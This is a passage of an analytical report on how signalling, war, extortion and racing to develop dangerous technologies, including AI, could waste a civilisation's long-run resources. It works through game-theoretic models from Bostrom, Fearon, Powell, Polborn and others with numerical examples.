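The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, considers a possible benefit of signalling. He worries that competition might eventually eliminate the activities that make life worthwhile, and asks whether signalling could save them. People dance, joke and write poetry partly to show off qualities that are hard to observe. If their descendants still needed to show off, they might keep doing these things even in a fiercely competitive world. Bostrom doubts that we can count on this, for three reasons.

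First, many extravagant displays in nature exist to attract mates, and advanced beings may reproduce asexually, for example by copying digital minds. This would remove one large source of display, but beings that copied themselves could still want allies, customers or a reputation for strength. Bostrom himself gives the example of states building huge road systems and landing people on the Moon for prestige.

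His second reason, which matters more for the question of waste, is that advanced beings might be able to prove things about themselves with fewer resources. Lenders already give more weight to bank statements than to designer suits and Rolex watches. In the future, an auditing firm might directly inspect a client and certify that it has some quality. The certificate would still be very hard to fake, but an honest client could get one for much less than an extravagant display would cost.

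Suppose Spence's model included a test that costs 0.05 and reveals how much a worker can produce. More able workers would take it instead of spending 0.75 on schooling, and the share of output spent on signalling would fall from 25% to under 2%. Wasteful signalling is therefore easier to escape than an arms race, because each of these workers gains by switching and needs nobody's permission to do so.

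But auditing only works if the auditor is trustworthy and the client is willing to be inspected. A firm may not want to show its rivals its best ideas, and a state may not want to reveal where its weapons are. Inspecting what somebody owns is also much easier than predicting what they will do, so traits such as willingness to fight may remain hard to prove. Bostrom suggests in the same paper that scanning minds and controlling motivations might let advanced beings commit themselves verifiably to an alliance. If that works, few important traits may stay unverifiable, but if it doesn't, costly displays could survive for the claims that matter most between rivals.

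### Some displays are worth having

Bostrom's third reason for doubt is that some displays are more valuable than others. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatch ceremonies by publicly destroying vast amounts of wealth. He also doubts the value of chasing expensive fashions and of the posturing that leads to gang violence. But music, humour and poetry make life better even if their creators meant to show off.

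The chiefs' destruction was wasteful by the earlier test, because if they had all destroyed half as much, their ranking would have stayed the same and more blankets and canoes would have survived. Poets might also keep their ranking if they all wrote half as much, but readers would miss the poems. In the product at the start, destroying wealth only reduces the share of resources left over. Art also uses up resources, but it is one of the things resources are for.

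Competition doesn't reliably pick the better kind of signal. A signal has to be hard to fake, and burning a fortune is as hard to fake as composing a symphony. Cronk, in *The application of animal signaling theory to human phenomena*, adds that not every cost a signaller bears helps keep the signal honest. People might therefore be able to reduce the cost of a beautiful display without making it less convincing.

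Bostrom's second and third points are also in tension. Easy auditing would save the resources that people now spend on display, but it would also remove one competitive reason to make art. Artists could still make it because they and others enjoyed it. But if everyone who spent resources on enjoyment were at a competitive disadvantage, art might not survive without its value as a signal, and reducing waste could also leave fewer things worth having.

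### Could display grow along with wealth?

Signalling can waste a large part of the cosmic endowment only if it keeps using a large share of resources as civilisation gets richer. Spence's model gives one reason why it might. If all workers become a thousand times more productive, a less able worker gains 1,000 by passing as able, so schooling has to cost that worker more than 1,000 to be a deterrent. The abler workers still spend between a sixth and a third of total output on schooling. Similarly, if someone could gain a galaxy by lying, a signal that deterred lying only by being costly would have to use up about a galaxy's worth of the liar's resources. An honest sender could use far less if the signal were much easier for them to send. A large enough fine for lying would also prevent the waste, unless the liar owned too little to pay it.

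Unverifiable claims are more dangerous when the stakes are high and the parties have little to lose. Great distances might make this worse, because two civilisations a million light years apart would need two million years to exchange a question and an answer, which would make it hard to check claims or punish lies. But civilisations that far apart might also have little to gain from impressing each other.

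People can also compete in display to rank above others, even if everyone already knows how rich they are. Auditing wouldn't help then, and neither would growth, because only one person can rank first however rich the society is. Hopkins and Kornienko (2004), in *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, model people who care about their rank in spending on a status good, and find that each spends more on it than is efficient. In a richer society, almost everyone spends more on the status good, and people are worse off *at each level of income*. Growth doesn't necessarily make everyone worse off, since most people's incomes also rise, but someone whose income stays the same while others get richer is worse off.

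The effect of inequality on display also depends on how people compare themselves. In models where people care about rank, inequality usually reduces display, because when incomes are far apart, a little extra spending overtakes fewer people. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins 2021) considers people who care how *far* they are above or below others. If they like being ahead as well as disliking being behind, greater inequality can make most people spend more on display and leave people at every income level worse off. A future with a few enormously rich settlements could therefore have either more or less display, depending on whether its inhabitants cared about their rank or their distance from others.

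Spending on display can grow without taking up a larger share of income. Hopkins notes that richer people generally spend more on visible consumption, but a smaller share of their income. This is mildly reassuring, but it compares rich and poor people within a society, and a whole society may behave differently as it grows richer.

The evidence from households is mixed. In *Conspicuous Consumption and Visible Inequality*, Ferrer, Gonzalez and Nesterova (2025) classify clothing, personal care, vehicles and meals away from home as visible goods, which make up about 22% of American household spending in their data. They estimate that total spending between 2010 and 2018 might have been up to 25% lower if other people's consumption had not distorted it. This would be a huge effect, but it doesn't measure waste, because 25% is an upper figure, it exceeds all spending on visible goods, and households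 still got cars and meals for their money. They found no comparable effect before the 2008 recession, and suspect that low interest rates and social media contributed to the later one. That would make the effect specific to that period rather than a general result of getting richer.

Display might even make a society richer. *Sexual selection, conspicuous consumption and economic growth* proposes that it contributed to the emergence of modern growth. In the paper's model, men work to pay for conspicuous goods that show their quality to women. Men who do this have more children, so the habit spreads, people work more and the economy grows. If this happened, some of what looks like waste contributed to later prosperity.

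The model relies on people working more to pay for display. But Ferrer and colleagues find that greater visible inequality leads American households to save less and buy fewer things that others can't see, and lower savings could slow growth. Even when people do work more, the extra work isn't a benefit in itself if they give up leisure they valued to buy things that only preserve their rank. The best case for display is that it might encourage inventions that remain useful after the fashion passes.

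That benefit would probably shrink in the very long run. Inventions may help a civilisation reach more of the cosmic endowment or use it better, but no amount of work can increase the endowment itself. Once a civilisation has the technology it needs and has settled everything it can reach, any galaxy it uses for display is unavailable for anything else.

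## Why might advanced civilisations fight, and what could be lost?

Arms and displays divert resources from better uses, but war can destroy those resources and kill the people who would have used them. It is odd that rational rivals ever fight, since both sides would be better off agreeing at the start to whatever division of the disputed goods the war would produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why they sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

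### Why some peaceful split beats war

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 20 by fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each of them, so both would prefer any split that gives each side more than 30, such as 31 for one and 69 for the other.

More generally, if A wins with probability p, and war costs A and B fractions c_A and c_B of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share x satisfies

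p − c_A < x < p + c_B

The width of this range is c_A + c_B, the total cost of the war. If A becomes stronger, the range moves but doesn't disappear. With an 80% chance of winning, A would demand at least 60, and B would concede up to 100 rather than fight. Lower costs shrink the range. If fighting cost each side only 1 and both were equally likely to win, the range would run from 49 to 51.

The expectation of gain therefore doesn't fully explain why a state went to war, because a state that expects to gain 60 by fighting could get more than 60 by negotiating. The lack of a world government to stop them explains why states *can* fight, but not why they fail to settle.

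The argument assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their territory (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception) and that each state acts as a single decision-maker. Fearon sets aside leaders who start wars and leave others to suffer the consequences, although he thinks they matter a great deal in practice. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) models such leaders. Suppose a faction takes 90% of its state's resources while in office and 10% when out. It has a 50% chance of staying in office if there is peace and a 90% chance if the state wins a war. The state has a 70% chance of winning, and war would destroy a tenth of the prize, which is worth 100. If a rival offered the whole prize without a fight, the faction would expect to get 50. By fighting it expects 0.7 × 90 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 52. So it fights, even though the state as a whole expects only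 63 from war and could have had 100.

### Secrets and bluffs

Rivals may also fail to agree on a split within the peaceful range because each has secrets about its strength or its willingness to fight. Suppose A demands a share of a prize of 100, and B can either accept or fight. Each side has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost A 20, so fighting is worth 30 to A. A thinks war is equally likely to cost B 5 or 40. A tough B, for whom war costs 5, will fight unless it keeps at least 45, while a weak B will settle for 10. If A demands 55, B accepts either way and A gets 55. If A demands 90, a weak B accepts and a tough B fights, so A expects 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60. A therefore demands 90, and half of the time this leads to a war that leaves both sides worse off than an even split.

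B can't prevent this just by telling A that it is tough. A weak B would say the same, because it would keep 45 instead of 10 if A believed the claim. So A learns nothing from the claim and ignores it.

Fearon finds this problem in the crisis before the First World War. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders had little reason to believe him, and their secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain of winning, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50%. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely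 to work.

A state can make its claims more credible with a signal such as mobilising its troops, but only if a weak state would be afraid to send the same signal. Weak states fear war most, so states may have to run a real risk of war to show that they are willing to fight one. Some even fight mainly for their reputation, as when a small nation resists a much larger one to show future invaders that it is hard to subdue.

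Secrets are a better explanation for why wars start than for why they last, because after a few years of fighting each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do. Yet Powell cites figures showing that, of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten. Many of these wars must therefore have continued for some reason other than ignorance.

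### Promises that nobody can enforce

Rivals who know everything about each other may still fight if they have a commitment problem, in which a deal they all prefer to fighting fails because one side would later gain by breaking it.

One cause is an advantage to striking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the prize is worth 100, war costs each side 20, and whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 75 − 20 = 55 to either side, so each needs at least 55 to accept peace, but there is only 100 to share. If attacking first won 65% of the time, each side would need 45, and only splits that gave each side between 45 and 55 would be stable. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out peace completely. Europe's leaders believed in large ones in 1914,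 but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more likely that such advantages narrow the range of stable splits and make other problems harder to solve.

A more common cause is a shift in power. Suppose two states share an income of 100 a year, and each values next year's income at 90% of this year's, so all income from this year on is worth 1,000 to them. The declining state has an 80% chance of winning a war today, but only a 30% chance from next year. War permanently destroys a fifth of all income, and the winner takes the rest.

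If the declining state attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 640. If it waits, it can get at most all 100 this year. From next year, its rival could expect 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year from fighting, and so won't accept less than that in peace. This leaves at most 44 a year for the declining state, which is worth 396 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 496, so the declining state attacks even if its rival offers it all 100 this year.

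Both sides would prefer a permanent deal in which the declining state got 75 a year and its rival got 25, since these shares are worth 750 and 250, compared with 640 and 160 from war. But the rival can't be trusted to accept 25 once it is strong enough to get 56. The prospect of having to accept a worse peace later is enough to make the declining state fight now, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack.

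In Powell's model, whether rivals fight depends on how large the shift in power is compared with the damage from war. If war destroys a fraction d of everything, very patient rivals fight when the declining side's chance of winning falls by more than d/(1 − d) before it can act again. This threshold is 25 percentage points for a war that destroys a fifth of everything, and about one point for a war that destroys 1%. If war destroyed half of everything, even a fall from certain victory to certain defeat wouldn't be enough to make them fight. A slow decline is also safer than a sudden one of the same total size, because the rising side can compensate its rival a little at a time.

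Sometimes the thing in dispute is itself a source of power. A strategic border region, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, makes its owner stronger in the next dispute, so giving it up may lead to further demands. Small concessions can still keep the peace if each changes the balance of power only slightly, but a concession that changes it a lot at once risks war. Star systems might also be a source of power, since whoever owned them could use their energy to claim or attack others.

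Some prizes seem impossible to share, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war in principle but doubts that it often does, because rivals can usually offer money or concessions on something else. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses reportedly did to allocate construction contracts. Powell argues that indivisible prizes are really a commitment problem. If two equal rivals toss a coin for a prize of 100, each expects 50, compared with 30 from war. But after the toss the loser has nothing and could still expect 30 by fighting, so the coin toss works only if something forces the loser to accept the result.

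### Peace can cost more than war

Rivals who can't trust each other have to pay for weapons every year to keep the peace, and this can make war the better option for both. Suppose two equal states each earn 50 a year and must spend 10 of it on arms to deter the other, which leaves each with 40. A war would permanently destroy 15% of their joint income, but the winner could disarm and keep the remaining 85 a year. An even chance of winning that is worth 42.5 a year, so patient states would both rather fight than go on deterring each other. If the war would destroy 25%, an even chance of the remaining 75 would be worth only 37.5, and they would keep the peace.

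Powell shows that, leaving aside any extra advantage to the attacker, patient rivals fight when war would destroy a smaller share of their income than they spend on arms. He quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". States today spend about 2.5% of world output on their armed forces, so by this rule war would be cheaper than peace only if it destroyed less than about that share of income.

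The example also changes Fearon's puzzle slightly, because war wastes 15% of everything while armed peace wastes 20%. Both are worse than peace without weapons, which the two states can't have because if either disarmed, the other could attack it. A future without wars might therefore still lose a lot to preventing them, and the losses would continue for as long as the rivals were able to attack.

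Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, studies how far such rivals can cut their spending on arms. In his model, two states repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and arms also affect how they settle other disputes. They can agree to limit their arms, but only as long as neither is tempted to attack, a limit he calls the war constraint. Arming makes this constraint harder to meet because it leaves a state with less to lose from war. If a state with a budget of 50 spends 12 on arms instead of 10, it has 38 left to enjoy in peace instead of 40. Its rival must then arm more to deter it, which leaves the rival with less to lose as well. Both sides can therefore keep spending on arms even when they understand each other perfectly, whereas in the usual account of an arms race, peaceful states arm because they are unsure of each other's intentions.

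### What verification and contracts could fix

If rivals could verify each other's strength and costs, A would know whether it could safely demand 90 or only 55, and a bluff would be pointless. Inspection wouldn't have helped Japan in 1904 if it had revealed the war plans to Russia. But a trusted auditor like those discussed in the last section might have been able to certify that Japan had an even chance of winning without revealing the plans.

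Verification doesn't solve commitment problems. The declining state in the example attacks because it already knows everything it needs to know. Better information could even bring some wars forward. Powell argues that Britain went to war in 1939 partly because it had become surer of what Hitler wanted and was unwilling to give it to him. Britain had found it easier to make concessions while it still hoped they would satisfy him.

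Binding contracts would remove most of the other reasons to fight. The rising state could commit to not demanding more later, the gunslingers could agree not to shoot, and the loser of a coin toss would have to honour the result. Rivals could also agree to disarm if they had some way to detect hidden weapons. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, suggests that superintelligent AI could make iron-clad contracts possible. But contracts alone wouldn't stop A from gambling on a demand for 90, because nothing forces the two sides to agree on terms. With both verification and contracts, rational rivals would have little reason to fight unless they valued fighting itself or their leaders profited from war.

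Civilisations that lack these tools could still avoid war. Most states have secrets and can't bind themselves to agreements, yet most are at peace most of the time. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. The theory is more useful for working out what would make war between future civilisations more or less likely.

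### Would distance bring war or peace?

Some people think settling space would make war much more likely. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, lists the political scientist Daniel Deudney and the philosopher Émile Torres among the writers who warn that settlement could lead to catastrophe and suffering on an astronomical scale. Deudney's book *Dark Skies* inspired Torres's argument, which Torres summarised in the magazine *Nautilus* in 2018.

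Torres expects settlers on different worlds to evolve, modify their bodies and minds, and develop their own religions and politics. After long enough, they might not understand one another's intentions or even believe that the others were conscious. Each would arm in case its neighbours were hostile, and the neighbours would take this as a sign of hostility. A common government couldn't keep order, because even from a planet 20 light years away, a call for help would take 20 years to arrive, and help travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80. Torres also doubts that deterrence would work, because there might be billions of species and the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. Future weapons might be so powerful that a brief gap in a civilisation's defences would be fatal, which would tempt even peaceful civilisations to strike first.

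Mistrust alone wouldn't lead to war, as Fearon points out about similar arguments on Earth, because rivals who mistrust each other still have a reason to bargain. But several of Torres's points fit the bargaining theory. Alien minds would be harder to read, which would leave more room for bluffing and misjudgement. If attackers could stay anonymous, nobody could punish them for breaking a promise. The advantage of striking first is probably the most important point, because if it is large enough, no peace is stable.

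The astronomer Milan Ćirković disputes that advantage in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres. An invader would have to carry its forces across interstellar space, while defenders could wait at home with better information and a whole planetary system to supply them. He estimates that defenders would have an advantage of orders of magnitude unless the invader had far better technology, which he thinks very unlikely between two civilisations descended from humanity. An invader that wanted matter and energy could also get them from undefended stars, since over a billion would remain even if civilisations had settled 99% of the Milky Way.

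Ćirković also rejects Torres's idea of weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take as much energy as turning more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and the stars would need tens or hundreds of millions of years to drift apart. This is a good objection to destroying a galaxy, but killing everyone in one might take far less energy. Torres also mentions speculation that empty space is unstable, and that a powerful particle accelerator could start a bubble of destruction that would spread at the speed of light. Ćirković replies that physicists don't know whether space is unstable, and that such remote possibilities shouldn't guide decisions.

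Ćirković's other main argument is less convincing. He expects beings that have left biological evolution behind to lose the aggression and territorial instincts it produced. Perhaps they will, but the conflicts in the examples above don't depend on those instincts. The declining state attacks because its rival can't make a binding promise, and a digital mind without aggressive instincts could face the same choice. Ćirković accepts that such beings could still have conflicting goals.

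He is more convincing when he says that staying on Earth wouldn't avoid the problem. People could become just as diverse here, and they could reach one another much more easily. Messages cross the solar system in minutes or hours, and if people lived longer, the delays between nearby stars would be comparable, relative to their lifespans, to those in ancient empires. Only settlements thousands or millions of light years apart would be as isolated as Torres describes. Torres's argument also assumes that there are no hostile aliens. If there are, a humanity confined to one planet would be an easy target.

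Distance also has two opposite effects on the temptation to attack a rising power. Someone watching a rival 1,000 light years away sees it as it was 1,000 years ago, and a fleet sent in response needs at least another 1,000 years to arrive. A young civilisation could grow enormously in that time, so its neighbours might want to attack as soon as they noticed it. But their fleet would face an enemy with at least 2,000 years of growth that they hadn't seen when they sent it, which makes attacking much less attractive. The temptation should fade once everyone has reached the limits of technology and there is no territory left to claim, because the balance of power would then change very little. The expansion of the universe would eventually make war between distant groups impossible, since in about 100 billion years galaxy clusters that gravity doesn't hold together will have lost all contact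 with each other.

Most wars in such a future would also be small compared with the cosmic endowment. A war that ruined an entire galaxy would destroy about one part in 20 billion of it, and 200 million galaxies would have to be ruined before the loss reached 1%. War could therefore consume a large share of the endowment in two main ways. A single early war could end civilisation while everybody still lives close together, or the same conditions could cause wars nearly everywhere.

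### Burning what an invader wants

Defenders might be able to deter invaders without defeating them. In his work on races to claim galaxies, Sandberg assumes that once a group has claimed resources, nobody can take them. He reasons that a civilisation able to turn matter into energy could waste all its resources before an invader captured them, so the invader would use up resources on the attack and gain nothing. Ćirković makes a similar point about plunder.

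This seems a reasonable assumption, but it has a commitment problem of its own. Suppose an invader spends 5 to seize a star system worth 100. If the defenders burn everything, the invader loses 5. But the invader could offer them 20 to surrender the system intact. Accepting would leave the defenders with 20 instead of nothing, and the invader would gain 75. An invader who expects them to accept therefore has reason to attack. The threat to burn everything deters invasion only if the defenders would carry it out even when it no longer served a purpose, for example because they had left the decision to a machine they couldn't switch off.

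Such a machine makes conquest rarer but each failure of deterrence worse. An ordinary conqueror takes over most of the resources and may still use them for something worthwhile, but a scorched system is useless to everyone. Suppose ordinary defences leave a 20% chance of a war that destroys a tenth of the system. The expected loss is 2%. If a guaranteed scorched-earth response has a 1% chance of failing to deter, the expected loss falls to 1%. If that chance is 3%, the expected loss is 3%, and ordinary defences would preserve more on average. The defenders may prefer the machine even then, because they also care about keeping the system for themselves.

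Sandberg notes an exception for invaders who want something other than resources, and this is where his assumption is weakest against Torres. If a civilisation attacks because it fears a future rival, a rival that burns its own star system achieves much of what the attacker wanted. The same is true of an invader that wants to eradicate a heresy, though Ćirković thinks such an invader would need fewer resources to broadcast its ideas than to send an army. So scorched earth mostly deters invaders who want resources, and probably does much less to deter those who attack out of fear.

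### Threats that target what others value

While a scorched-earth defence destroys resources that the attacker wants, an extortionist threatens to produce something that the victim hates. In the example in Forethought's essay, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he does, she uses them for things he thinks worthless. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, he would probably prefer a world in which Alice had never existed.

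Extortion differs from war because the parties needn't have any dispute over resources, and because carrying out a threat can do harm far out of proportion to the resources it uses. It is still wasteful competition, since one party uses the threat to gain at the other's expense, and carrying it out helps nobody.

A rational Alice wouldn't threaten Bob if she knew he would refuse, and a rational Bob might give in if he knew she would follow through. So punishment should happen mostly when one side misjudges the other, as in the bluffing example. It could also happen if both sides committed themselves too early, Alice to punishing every refusal and Bob to refusing every demand. Great distances could make this more likely, because each side might commit long before hearing of the other's commitment.

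Binding commitments, which would prevent many wars, could therefore make extortion worse. A rising state could use them to promise restraint, but Alice could also use them to promise cruelty. A legal system could allow promises of restraint and forbid promises of cruelty, but Forethought isn't sure that it would be stable or that everyone would agree to it. People with good values might also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

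How much would be lost if threats were carried out depends heavily on one's moral views. Suppose first that value is linear, so that twice the resources are always worth twice as much, and that 1% of all resources go to executed threats while the other 99% are used well. The result depends on how bad a unit of resources spent on harm is compared with how good a unit spent well is:

| Badness of a unit spent on harm, relative to the goodness of a unit spent well | Value of the future, as a share of the best possible |
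|---|---|
| Equal | 98% |
| 10 times as great | 89% |
| 50 times as great | 49% |
| 99 times as great | 0% |
| 200 times as great | −101% |

If goods and bads weigh about the same, executed threats that use a small share of resources do little damage. They would have to use something like 40% of all resources to reduce the future's value to 20% of its potential. A small share is disastrous only if bads weigh much more heavily than goods. They do on moral views that give priority to preventing suffering. They could also do so on other views if terrible experiences took far fewer resources to create than equally wonderful ones. An extortionist would look for the harms that took the fewest resources to produce.

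On views where value has a ceiling, it matters whether the ceiling is applied before or after subtracting the bad from the good. Suppose 99% of a vast universe goes well and 1% goes terribly. If the bad is subtracted first, the remaining good is still far more than enough to reach the ceiling, so the future is close to the best possible unless bads weigh very heavily. If good and bad are instead limited separately, the good reaches its ceiling, but the 1% also contains enough bad to reach the floor, the limit on how bad things can be. The future is then worth nothing overall if the floor is as far below zero as the ceiling is above it, and worse than nothing if the floor is lower or there isn't one.

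If value has a ceiling, ordinary waste is less worrying, because a civilisation could lose 99% of its star systems and still have enough. But if good and bad have separate limits, this becomes one of the most alarming views about threats, because even a tiny share of the universe is enough to do the threatened damage.

Executed threats could also make the future's value negative, but the product used earlier works only if that value is zero or more. If the value is negative, raising the chance of survival makes the expected outcome worse. So does saving resources from waste, if the same share of them still goes to carrying out threats.

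It is very unclear how likely this is. Forethought gives no estimate of how much would go to executed threats and says it hasn't studied the subject closely. Little public research exists, partly because people worry that spreading knowledge of threats could make them more common. Forethought still thinks that preventing them deserves serious effort, even if it requires sacrifices, because they could do great damage according to many moral views.

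## How does risk build up over repeated races?

A civilisation that is very likely to survive any given year can still be almost certain to die out within a few thousand years. The hazard rate is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If it stays at 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving n years is 0.999^n, which is 90% for a century, 37% for a thousand years and under 1% for five thousand.

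Now suppose the hazard halves every century. The yearly hazards add up to 0.1 in the first century, 0.05 in the second, 0.025 in the third and so on, so their sum never exceeds 0.2. When each year's hazard is small, the chance of survival is about e^(−sum). Here that is e^(−0.2), or 82%, however long the future lasts.

A falling hazard isn't enough if it falls too slowly or stops falling. Here is the chance of survival when the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and then changes in different ways:

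| What happens to the hazard | 1,000 years | 1 million years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 37% | almost 0% | 0% |
| It is half its initial level in the second century, a third in the third, and so on | 75% | 38% | 0% |
| It halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| It halves every century until it reaches one in a million a year | 82% | 30% | 0% |

In the last row, most of the total risk comes from a hazard of one in a million a year, which most people would ignore. The example near the start of this report used a 90% chance of survival. To reach that, a hazard that starts at 0.1% a year would have to halve about every 53 years and never level off.

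Nobody knows the true hazard, and this makes long-run survival more likely than the average hazard implies. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% a year or zero, so the average is 0.05%. At a constant 0.05%, civilisation would have almost no chance of lasting 20,000 years. But its chance is about 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the hazard is zero.

How fast the hazard can fall also depends on its source. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a technology, which adds up for as long as the technology exists, from the danger of developing something new, which adds up with each advance. Suppose civilisation has 20 more dangerous technologies to develop, each with a 2% risk of ending everything. It then has a 67% chance of getting through them all, after which this source of risk is gone. If racing between rivals raises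 the risk to 5% each time, the chance falls to 36%. If twice the resources are worth twice as much, this reduces expected value by as much as wasting 46% of the cosmic endowment would.

### Why races make each step more dangerous

During the Second World War, some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, objects that nobody could have known the figure so precisely, because the main risk was that the physicists were using the wrong model. An American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, for example, was 2.5 times as powerful as the bomb's designers had calculated. The Americans took the risk partly because they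 feared Germany would get the bomb first. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this kind of choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. They were writing about races to build the first powerful AI, but their model fits any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

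A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means ability matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of finishing first rises by ε/μ, and finishing first is worth se more to it than letting a rival do so. But the team had a 1/n chance of finishing first anyway, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when se/μ = 1/n, so

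s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

When e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each take half of the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity, e, reduces the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

The risk also depends on what the teams know about one another. With e = 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

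| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. If teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the most risks, but a weak team wins only if all its rivals are weak too. That is less likely with more teams, so at μ = 10 five teams are safer than two. If every team's capability is public, the leader skimps on safety whenever a rival is close behind, and the top two teams are usually closer in capability when more teams compete.

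Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge, though. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk is 42% if both teams' capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

### The most reckless rival sets the risk

In that model, only the winner can cause a disaster. Polborn instead considers rivals who all use a risky technology and choose how tightly to restrict it. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, which helps its owner in a Tullock contest like the one described earlier. But if anyone loosens them beyond some unknown threshold, everybody suffers a catastrophe.

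A player who is more careful than the most reckless one is less likely to win and makes no one safer, so every player does better by matching the most reckless. In equilibrium, they all choose the same restrictions, which depend only on how much the player who values winning most values it.

Suppose losing the contest but surviving is worth 0, winning is worth 0.1, and a catastrophe is worth −1. A single developer would take no risk. With two rivals, if the exponent in the contest is 3 and risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% risk of catastrophe. If the exponent is 30, so that a small advantage nearly decides the contest, the risk is 42%. Each rival's expected payoff is then about −0.39, compared with 0.05 if both were completely safe. These figures are for the safest equilibrium. Everybody dropping all restrictions is also an equilibrium,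 since nobody gains by being careful alone.

Surprisingly, Polborn's players are more careful when they have more rivals. With ten players, the risks fall to 2.6% and 21%. Relaxing precautions slightly is less likely to win a race against nine opponents than against one, but a catastrophe is just as bad for each player.

If everybody faces the same threshold, then once one player has gone a certain distance safely, another can go equally far without adding any risk. But if ten rivals each had an independent 2.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23%. In Gan's model of competing AI labs, each lab adds its own hazard, and the total risk rises with the number of labs in the cases he calculates. A large civilisation would probably have many separate ways to cause an accident, so it would be unwise to assume that extra competitors add no risk.

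### When does it help to know what rivals can do?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model of Armstrong and colleagues, so the more capable state is no longer certain to win. A number, m, measures how decisive a lead is. Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because cutting corners is then more likely to change who wins.

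When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, but states that discover they are close cut corners to get ahead. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' worked example, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. At m = 6, a state that gains a small lead by giving up a tenth of the possible precautions has a 65% chance of winning.

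They illustrate both effects with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly in response. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate public information might have prevented much of this build-up. But when the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite, the United States sped up a satellite programme that it had given low priority.

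These cases show how information can speed up or slow down a race, but they are weak evidence about safety, because building more missiles isn't the same as taking fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues also chose them to illustrate the model, not to test it.

Information may be more useful if rivals can respond to what they learn. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Their technology is dangerous only while it is ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed speed.

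Suppose safety research advances at half of the firms' top speed. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% a year, while its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. If both firms slow to the safe speed, each gives up 5 percentage points of annual profit growth. If only one slows down, it gives up 10. When racing carries a constant hazard below 5% a year, the firms race, because racing together is more profitable than slowing down together. Above 10%, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival doesn't, so they can't both go on racing forever. Between 5% and 10%, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

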